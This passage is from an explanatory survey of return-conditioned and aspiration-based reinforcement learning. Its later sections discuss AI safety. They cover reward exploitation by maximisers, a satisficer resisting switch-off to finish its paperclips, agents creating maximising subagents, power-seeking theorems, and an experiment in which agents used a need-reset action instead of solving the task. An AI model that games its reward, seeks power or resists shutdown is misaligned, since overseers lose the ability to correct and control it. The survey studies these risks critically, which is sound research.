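where β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent chose a in s, and the other two terms are the probabilities of a return-to-go of g with and without knowing the action. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for several returns at once, such as a reward and a safety cost.

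Suppose the records of the two-day job contain each of the three actions equally often, and a user asks for 10. If the agent earns 6 on the first day, it needs 4 more, so it works steadily, which is the only action that paid 4 in the records. If it earns 0, it still needs 10, so it gambles, which is the only action that paid 10. Its return is 10 with probability 3/4, but its mean return is 7.5.

Dima and colleagues describe the goal of Decision Transformers as making the expected return equal the target. No agent could average 10 in this job. An agent can average 7 by always working steadily, but imitation has trouble with that target too. No recorded episode returned exactly 7, so the formula is undefined there and the network has to generalise from its behaviour at other targets. Rescaling the aspiration avoids this problem because it needs only the ends of the feasible range.

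### Luck in the records

Imitation can fail even when the records contain the requested return. Suppose the user asks for 6 and the agent earns 6 on day one. Resting on day two would guarantee a total of 6. The agent needs nothing more, so it imitates the records with no pay on day two. One-third of those records come from gambles that lost, so the agent gambles a third of the time, and half of those gambles raise its total to 16.

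Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which this mistake is more costly. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third never pays exactly 1. If the records contain all three equally often, two-thirds of the episodes that paid 1 come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble. An agent asked for 1 copies these proportions, so it averages

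2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would only make the agent copy the proportions more accurately.

Paster and his co-authors prove that, with unlimited data, an agent that imitates episodes with a given outcome will always achieve that outcome if and only if selecting those episodes leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting by return violates this condition in the two-day job, because a gamble pays 10 half the time, but pays 10 every time among the records with a return-to-go of 10 on day two.

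Their method, ESPER, first sorts episodes into clusters that reflect what the agent did but not how chance turned out. One network learns to predict the next state using the episode's cluster, while another learns to assign clusters that don't help with this prediction. ESPER then labels each episode with its cluster's average return instead of its own return, and trains a return-conditioned network on these labels as usual.

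If the clusters in the two-day job matched the three actions, every episode with steady work would be labeled 7, whether it returned 4 or 10. An agent asked for 7 would then work steadily and average 7.

They tested ESPER on their gambling example and two games. One was Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and the other was a version of the puzzle game 2048 that pays 1 for building a tile of 128. The table compares the best average returns with those of Decision Transformer and of conservative Q-learning, which learns action values from recorded data. The highest possible average is 1 in each task:

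| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the text of the paper gives its highest average in Connect Four as 0.2. In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many. In the same game, changing the target could set ESPER's success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. However, ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can make training unstable.

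### When imitation works

Earlier tests had missed the problem because the usual benchmarks, simulated robots and Atari games, involve almost no chance. Brandfonbrener and his co-authors prove that imitation works well in such environments under certain conditions. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they assume that:

1. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
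2. Each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
3. The remaining target falls by exactly the reward received.

The agent's mean return then falls short of the requested return by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If nothing is random, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2. With α = 0.01, the bound is 10.2, which is useless because no return can exceed 10.

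The dependence on α is unavoidable. Suppose one action always returns 0.99, and another returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. An agent asked for a return of 1 always takes the second action, because only that action can return 1, and so averages 0.01. According to the economics survey, asking for a high return selects actions with a high upper tail instead of a high mean.

Asking for 0.99 would solve this problem, but sometimes no request makes the agent choose the best action reliably. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, a bad one does so with probability 0.01, and both give 0 otherwise. If the recorded agent took the good action only 1% of the time, each action accounts for half of the episodes with reward 1. An agent asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, and an agent asked for 0 chooses the bad action almost every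 time.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) studies versions of these methods that keep collecting new episodes. It proves that their policies and values change continuously as a deterministic process becomes slightly random, and gives the first explicit estimates of how much they change.

Coverage can be a problem even in a deterministic environment. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent chooses between a loop that can pay 1 per step and one that can pay 0.5. The recorded agent seldom took the paying action in the better loop, so returns of H/2 or less over H steps usually came from the worse one. A user therefore has to request a return above H/2 to make the agent prefer the better loop. At most one recorded episode in 10^(H/2) has such a return, which is one in ten billion for 20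 steps.

Dynamic programming avoids this difficulty because it combines information about single steps. Suppose turning left at A earns 5, while turning right leads to B. Every recorded episode that went from A to B earned nothing after B, but episodes that reached B from elsewhere went on to earn 10. Q-learning can combine these records and learn to turn right at A. An imitator asked for 10 at A has no example to follow, and in general it cannot stitch parts of different episodes together.

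### Making the agent respond to the request

The requested return may also have little effect on a trained network's behavior. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several variants of Decision Transformer on simulated robots, with target returns spaced 100 apart and 30 episodes per target. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the returns achieved hardly changed with the target.

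Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains a second network to estimate action values. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and compares the values of the actions chosen before and after. If a higher request leads to an action with a lower value, or a lower request to one with a higher value, the policy network receives a penalty equal to the difference in value. Yang and Zhang report much closer agreement between requested and actual returns, and one trained model could also run at different speeds on request.

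Their theoretical explanation is weaker than this result. The bound they use on the gap between requested and actual returns grows with the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of possible policies. Requiring higher requests to lead to better actions rules out many policies, but lowers the bound by a factor of only about 1.6 even with 1,000 actions. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent approaches one that maximises the estimated values as the requested return grows without limit.

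The penalty corrects only the order of the responses. In the two-day job, resting has the lowest value, steady work the next, and gambling the highest. An imitator that works steadily when it needs 4 and gambles when it needs 10 already satisfies this order, so the penalty would not change its behaviour, and it would still average only 5 when it needs 10.

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Doctor, a method that uses action values to choose actions as well as in training. At each step, Doctor generates candidate actions for several returns near the target, estimates each action's value, and takes the action whose value is closest to the target. In tests on simulated robots where the data contained few high-return episodes, it came closer to the requested returns than imitation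 alone. In a simulated clinical task, changing the target shifted the balance between better treatment results and the risk of side effects.

Pei and colleagues prove that if some candidate action has a value near the target and the value estimates are accurate, the chosen action's true value is also near the target. This result covers a single decision, not the average over whole episodes. Suppose an agent in the two-day job aims for 7, subtracts each reward from the target, and knows the true values. After earning 6, it needs 1 more and rests, because resting has the closest value, 0. After earning 0, it still needs 7 and gambles, because gambling has the closest value, 5. Its mean return is therefore 5.5 rather than 7.

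### Planning with stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues state explicitly what the agent should do when it cannot hit the target exactly. Their agents keep track of the stock, the running total of rewards adjusted for discounting, which here starts at minus the target. If c_t is the stock at step t and G_t is the discounted return from step t onwards, then

c_t + G_t = (c_0 + G_0) / γᵗ.

The sum c_0 + G_0 is the final return minus the target. An agent can therefore control its final distance from the target by controlling c_t + G_t at every step, as long as the scale factor does not change which distributions the agent prefers.

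Their planning method is called distributional dynamic programming. For each pair of state and stock, the planner stores a whole return distribution instead of a single value. In each round, it selects the action that gives stock plus return the best-scoring distribution, using the distributions from the previous round for what happens afterwards. If episodes last at most n steps, n rounds are enough to find an optimal policy for any score that meets two conditions:

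1. If one policy's distributions are at least as good as another's from every starting pair of state and stock, they must also be at least as good when chance selects the starting pair.
2. If one distribution is at least as good as another, this must still hold after multiplying both returns by γ.

Both conditions are necessary. If a score violates either one, there is a process in which a planner can pick a wrong action even when it knows the optimal distributions.

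For discounted processes that may never end, they also require the score to be Lipschitz, which means that it can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two distributions. The loss from stopping after n rounds is then at most proportional to γⁿ. The table shows where the guarantee applies, with x standing for the return minus the target:

| Score | Limited length, γ = 1 | Limited length, γ < 1 | Unlimited length, γ < 1 |
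|---|---|---|---|
| mean of −\|x\| | yes | yes | yes |
| mean of min(x, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| mean of −x² | yes | yes | no |
| probability that x > 0 | yes | yes | no |
| probability that x exceeds a margin other than 0 | yes | no | no |

Nobody knows whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary, but the method can fail without it. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or take a reward of 1 and finish. Its objective is to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above 0. Waiting one more step is as good as finishing now, as long as the agent finishes later, so a planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting will wait for ever.

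CVaR fails the first condition, so the planner must first convert it into an average shortfall below a fixed level. Another failure occurs when a designer wants the return to follow a given distribution, such as an even chance of 0 or 1. A guaranteed return of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 are equally far from this distribution, but choosing between them with a fair coin matches it exactly.

### Close to the target or right on average

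Minimising the squared distance to a target may look like another way to make the mean return equal it, but the two goals can lead to different policies. For a return G and target T,

E[(G − T)²] = (E[G] − T)² + variance of G.

An agent that minimises this will accept a mean that is too low or too high if this reduces the variance enough. With a target of 7 in the two-day job, the expected squared distances on day two are:

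| Day one's pay | Rest | Work steadily | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 9 | 29 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 41 |

The agent works steadily after a bad day and rests after a good one, so its return is 4 or 6, with a mean of 5. Its expected squared distance from the target of 7 is 2² + 1 = 5. Always working steadily would give a mean of 7 but a variance of 9, so the expected squared distance would be 9.

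Whether a mean of 5 is a failure depends on the purpose of the target. Errors can cancel out for a household that stores apples, but a patient who needs a fixed dose of a drug cannot make up for half a dose today with one and a half tomorrow. Ávila Pires and his co-authors connect distance-based targets to homeostasis, in which an animal tries to keep quantities such as its energy reserves near a set point.

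The policy can also depend on how distance is measured. With a target of 7, minimising the absolute distance gives the same policy as minimising the squared distance. With a target of 10, the two differ after a bad day. Gambling then misses by 0 or 10 and steady work by 6, so the average absolute distance is 5 for gambling and 6 for work, while the average squared distance is 50 for gambling and 36 for work. The agent that minimises absolute distance therefore gambles, so its policy is the same as the imitator's, while the agent that minimises squared distance always chooses steady work.

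An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can also pursue such a goal if its state includes the stock. The designer sets each reward equal to the reduction in distance from the target, so an increase in distance gives a negative reward. With a target of 7, earning 6 reduces the distance from 7 to 1 and gives a reward of 6. Working steadily afterwards takes the agent from 1 below the target to 3 above it and gives a reward of −2. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so maximising their sum minimises the final distance.

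### One trained agent, many scores

To test the approach with learning, the same team built DηN (pronounced "din"). It adds the stock as an input to a version of DQN that estimates quantiles of the return for each action. In the tests below, DηN chooses the action whose return has the smallest estimated average absolute distance from the target.

In the first test, the agent moved around a grid of four by four cells, where one corner gave a reward of 2 per visit and another a reward of −1. The discount factor was 0.997. After 30 separate training runs, each agent received a range of targets, which the user set through the starting stock:

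| Requested return | Average return | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| −2 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| −8 | −7.87 | 0.13 |

Discounting makes some of these targets impossible to hit exactly. When given a return it had just achieved as its target, each agent came within about 0.03 of it every time. In a second grid, with γ = 0.5, the agents also learned to time their rewards. Each step of delay halves a reward's value, so an agent with a low target can wait before collecting it.

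The second test used the Atari game Pong, in which the agent gains 1 for each point it wins and loses 1 for each point it concedes. The results are averages over 12 training runs:

| Requested return | Average return | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent failed only at the highest target, which the researchers attribute to having too little useful training data for that target. They had to limit games to 25 seconds because discounting makes late points count for little. After 25 seconds, a point changes the return by only about 0.32.

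Success in Pong also depended on replacing the recorded starting stocks with random values between −9 and 9 before each update. This is possible because each recorded step is valid for every possible stock, just as recorded steps in *R2L* are valid for every possible remaining target. The researchers could not reproduce the results without this change.

Neither test involved much chance, so a method that matched the target on average could have produced similar results. Other grids had random rewards, but the agents in them optimised averages over the worst or best outcomes, not the distance to a target. A single trained agent took more or less risk as the researchers changed its starting stock.

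DηN depends heavily on accurate estimates. In one test, the agent had to finish as quickly as possible, with a penalty of 50 for each unit its return fell below a required level. When the required return was 0, the shortest route took 5 steps and the agent averaged 5.9. Raising the penalty to 500 should hardly have changed the best behaviour, but the average rose to 12.1 steps. The larger penalty magnified small errors in the estimated shortfall, so the agent collected unneeded reward before finishing.

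## Whether a target removes the pressure to maximise

SatisfIA's researchers propose aspirations mainly as a safety measure. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent that maximises a flawed reward tends towards extreme actions.
2. Many different policies can meet a target.
3. An agent with a target can therefore choose a mild policy.

An agent with a target can act mildly, but whether it does depends on the kind of target and on how the agent chooses among the policies that meet it.

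### What maximising does to a flawed reward

SatisfIA considers maximisation unsafe unless the objective perfectly matches what people want. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The agent does not aim for a crash, but its objective doesn't count one as a loss.

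Better search makes such a flaw more dangerous. Suppose one of 10,000 trading plans would crash the market and also earn the most. An agent that compares ten random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while an agent that compares all 10,000 always chooses it. Maximising profit would avoid plans that crash the market if they all lost money, but a designer can rarely check this in advance.

An agent with a profit target of $1 million has no reason to prefer the plan that earns the most. Critics object that a limited goal can still conflict with what people want. An agent that needs only a few trillion paperclips may resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has made them. SatisfIA's researchers reply that a system should refuse such a task, but the system then needs a reliable way to decide which tasks to refuse.

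### How much room a target leaves

The project supports the second step by counting dimensions. A randomised policy is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each probability the designer can set independently. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximises a given objective. The policies whose expected return equals a target typically form a surface with d − 1 dimensions. If any expected return within an interval is acceptable, the successful policies fill a region with all d dimensions.

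In the two-day job, an agent that ignores day one's pay has two probabilities to set, one for steady work and one for gambling. The possible policies form a triangle:

| Goal for the mean return | Policies that meet it | Share of the triangle's area |
|---|---|---|
| as high as possible | one corner | 0 |
| exactly 7 | a line segment | 0 |
| from 6 to 7 | a strip | 35% |
| from 7.9 to 8 | a small triangle at one corner | 0.2% |

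An agent with the goal in the last row almost maximises, yet its set of successful policies has as many dimensions as the set for the range from 6 to 7. The number of dimensions therefore shows that the agent has a choice, but not that any of the options are mild. The share of the area is more informative, but it also does not show how many of the successful policies are harmful.

### Dangerous ways to meet a target

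The segment for a mean of exactly 7 runs from steady work to gambling with probability 0.8 and otherwise resting. The latter is the same kind of lottery as in SatisfIA's warning about an agent that risks both an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A target for the mean also permits far more extreme gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected total of 10, which satisfies an agent that wants at least 9 on average. The same chance of making 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips would meet a target of exactly 9.

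An "at least" target also permits outright maximisation. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* warns about self-improving satisficers, reasoning that a maximiser's expected utility is never lower than a satisficer's. A reply to his post gives a case where becoming a maximiser seems to be the only way to meet the target. Sally wants an average of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her average before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her average to 9.

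Sally does not need to rewrite herself, since she could decide before the toss to refuse the 9. Her target is also the highest average achievable in this game, so meeting it requires maximising. With a target of 8.5, she could take the 9. The example therefore shows only that satisficers must sometimes maximise. Armstrong's more general point is that an "at least" target gives an agent no reason to avoid maximising.

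An exact target below the maximum gives an agent a reason not to maximise, but the agent might build a second agent to gather resources, and the second agent might keep maximising after the first has finished. SatisfIA's researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest a rule against causing other agents to maximise, but they leave it outside the project's scope.

Maximising the probability of meeting a target creates a different pressure. Suppose an agent with a target of at least nine paperclips has made nine and is 99.9% sure that it has counted correctly. A recount, a spare paperclip or a guard against theft would each raise the probability that it has at least nine. Unless these efforts reduce the probability in some other way, the agent always has a reason to do more. Asking for between 8 and 11 paperclips would stop the agent from making thousands, but not from recounting, because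 it would still be maximising a probability. A designer can remove this pressure by setting a target for the probability too, such as between 0.95 and 0.99.

### Power and the number of options

Keeping options open, for example by staying switched on, may be useful for many different goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to keep options open does not require maximisation. The paper calls a decision rule retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its utility function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to a larger set. Under most parameter settings, such a rule chooses from the larger set.

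One example of a retargetable rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Replacing 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from A to B. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to optimal, random and learned decisions, and warns that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

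The tendency can be just as strong with a target. Suppose that an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and later choose between two other outcomes. The three outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, in any of six possible orders:

| Decision rule | Average probability of switching off over the six orders |
|---|---|
| choose the best outcome | 1/3 |
| choose at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 1/3 |
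| switch off if that is worth at least 5 | 2/3 |

The target makes no difference here unless the agent also prefers to switch off. This supports the reply by SatisfIA's researchers that such counting arguments apply to agents that choose at random among adequate policies, whereas their agents would use explicit safety criteria. But those criteria only help when a safe option meets the target. If the target in this example were 10, an agent following the last rule would switch off only a third of the time.

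Turner and Tadepalli's result concerns the share of parameter settings that lead to a given choice. It is a reason to expect power-seeking unless something in the design prevents it, but it does not estimate how likely a particular system is to seek power, because designers do not pick settings at random.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative to maximising, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people normally take in a situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their probabilities in the base distribution.

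If harm is never negative, then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

This holds because restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. In the stock market example, suppose the base distribution gives each of the 10,000 plans the same probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks among the best 100, so it causes a crash 1% of the time. That is 100 times as often as the base distribution would, but a maximiser would cause a crash every time.

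The guarantee doesn't require the designer to know which plans are harmful, which is a major advantage over a bare target. It does require a base distribution that is already safe enough, and there are other limits:

- **Difficult tasks.** A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is roughly as selective as an agent that picks the best of 100 random actions. If only one action in a billion would solve a problem, q must be about one in a billion to make success likely, and the bound then allows a billion times the normal harm.
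- **Long tasks.** Choosing from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the method once to whole policies keeps the factor at 10, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.
- **Mixed side effects.** Suppose half of people's normal actions have side effects worth +100 and half −100, so they average zero. If all the top-ranked actions are in the harmful half, the quantilizer causes an average loss of 100. Multiplying an average of zero by 1/q gives no warning of this.

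### Choosing among adequate policies

Dima and colleagues' algorithm leaves part of each choice open for safety criteria. They suggest several, including low variance, which favours steady work over the lottery in the two-day job.

Another is closeness to a default policy, which might come from observing people. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the default's. Suppose people work steadily on day two with probability 0.8, and rest or gamble with probability 0.1 each. Always working has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22, and the lottery has a divergence of 1.80. The argument for quantilizers applies here too. Always working makes no action more than 1.25 times as likely as under the default, while the lottery makes gambling eight times as likely.

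A third criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of what follows under the policy that makes this entropy as large as possible:

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)), with H(s, a) = E[−log p(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)],

where the sum runs over the available actions and H is 0 at terminal states. If an agent has three buttons, each leading with certainty to a different final state, its disordering potential is log 3, or 1.1. In a control room with 1,000 such buttons, it is 6.9. An agent that avoids high values would stay out of the control room unless the task required it. Dima and colleagues relate this criterion loosely to power-seeking.

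Simple criteria can backfire, as SatisfIA's researchers found in an example of their own. An agent has seven days to collect 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. They tried two rules for avoiding extreme actions:

| Rule | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| keep the remaining target near the middle of what is feasible | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| keep each day's harvest close to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

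Harvesting two apples every day would have met the target without any extreme action. Both rules fail because they score each step without accounting for later ones. Disordering potential takes later steps into account, but a formula that does so can still leave out something important.

An agent that strictly minimised a flawed safety score would repeat the original problem with a new objective. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend choosing actions at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss combines several criteria. If two actions have losses of 0 and 1 and β is 2, the agent takes the worse one 12% of the time. Increasing β makes this rarer but makes the agent depend more on the safety score being right. Dima and colleagues argue that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". This is plausible if harmful policies are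 rare among those that meet the target, but SatisfIA's researchers accept that such policies may not be rare, so they do not rely on randomness alone.

Aspiration intervals help because they give the agent more freedom to follow its criteria. But an interval that extends to the maximum is an "at least" target again.

### A bounded reward that agents exploited

Some researchers hope to make rewards safer by limiting how much an agent can gain from them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea with a homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for relieving needs that build up over time, much as eating relieves hunger.

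In the main task, DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open or close doors. Each starts at 0.5 and can grow with every step. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, 0.75 at the start, and its homeostatic reward at each step is the reduction in drive. These rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so no policy can collect more than 0.75 from them. Reaching the goal quickly adds a separate reward of almost 1.

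Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. An agent that used it and ignored the task could still earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, he found a way to reach the goal that was worth at least 1.46 after discounting, using the reset once or twice. The best policy therefore solves the task. He trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on DoorKey and on a second task, KeyCorridor:

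| Task | Runs that solved it without the reset | Runs that solved it with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The DoorKey agents with the reset earned about 0.7 in total, less than half of what was possible. They behaved almost randomly and did not press the reset compulsively. In some settings they pressed it less often than a random agent would. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent already collects most of the 0.75 by pressing the reset now and then, so these frequent small rewards mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. He has not tested this explanation.

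In one DoorKey setting, all 20 runs succeeded with the homeostatic reward and no reset, 11 of 20 with the task reward alone, and one of 20 with the homeostatic reward and a reset that carried no penalty. A penalty of 0.01 per press of the reset raised this last figure to three, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted only three successes with the 0.1 penalty. He recorded his predictions before training and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed.

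Metoyer trained these agents without an aspiration to maximise the sum of the two rewards, and they failed to maximise it. The results are therefore not evidence against expectation targets as such, but they do show that a learner can still abandon a task when a cap removes the incentive to do so. A designer who trains an agent to meet a target faces the same problem, because the agent may not learn the behaviour that the objective favours.

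The evidence comes from one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. After the experiments, Metoyer also calculated the best possible returns for an agent that sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only the area in front of them.

### From small grids to large models

Metoyer speculates that a similar failure could occur in language models if training combines a rare task reward with a signal the model can satisfy by itself, such as its own assessment of its work. He stresses that his data provide no direct evidence on this.

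SatisfIA's researchers want to avoid such failures by writing the decision algorithm by hand and keeping it separate from the learned model of the world. The proof that the agent meets its target then applies to the decisions it actually makes. But in a large language model, training shapes both predictions and choices in a single network. Putting a target in the prompt does not give that network a feasibility interval or a rule for rescaling. A planner could use a large language model to predict the consequences of actions, but its guarantee would be only as reliable as those predictions.

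The researchers describe aspirations as a potentially necessary ingredient of safe AI rather than a complete plan. It is not yet clear that agents with exact targets are safer overall. Neither Dumas nor Dima and colleagues ran experiments comparing the harm done by an aspiration-based agent and by a maximiser given the same flawed reward.
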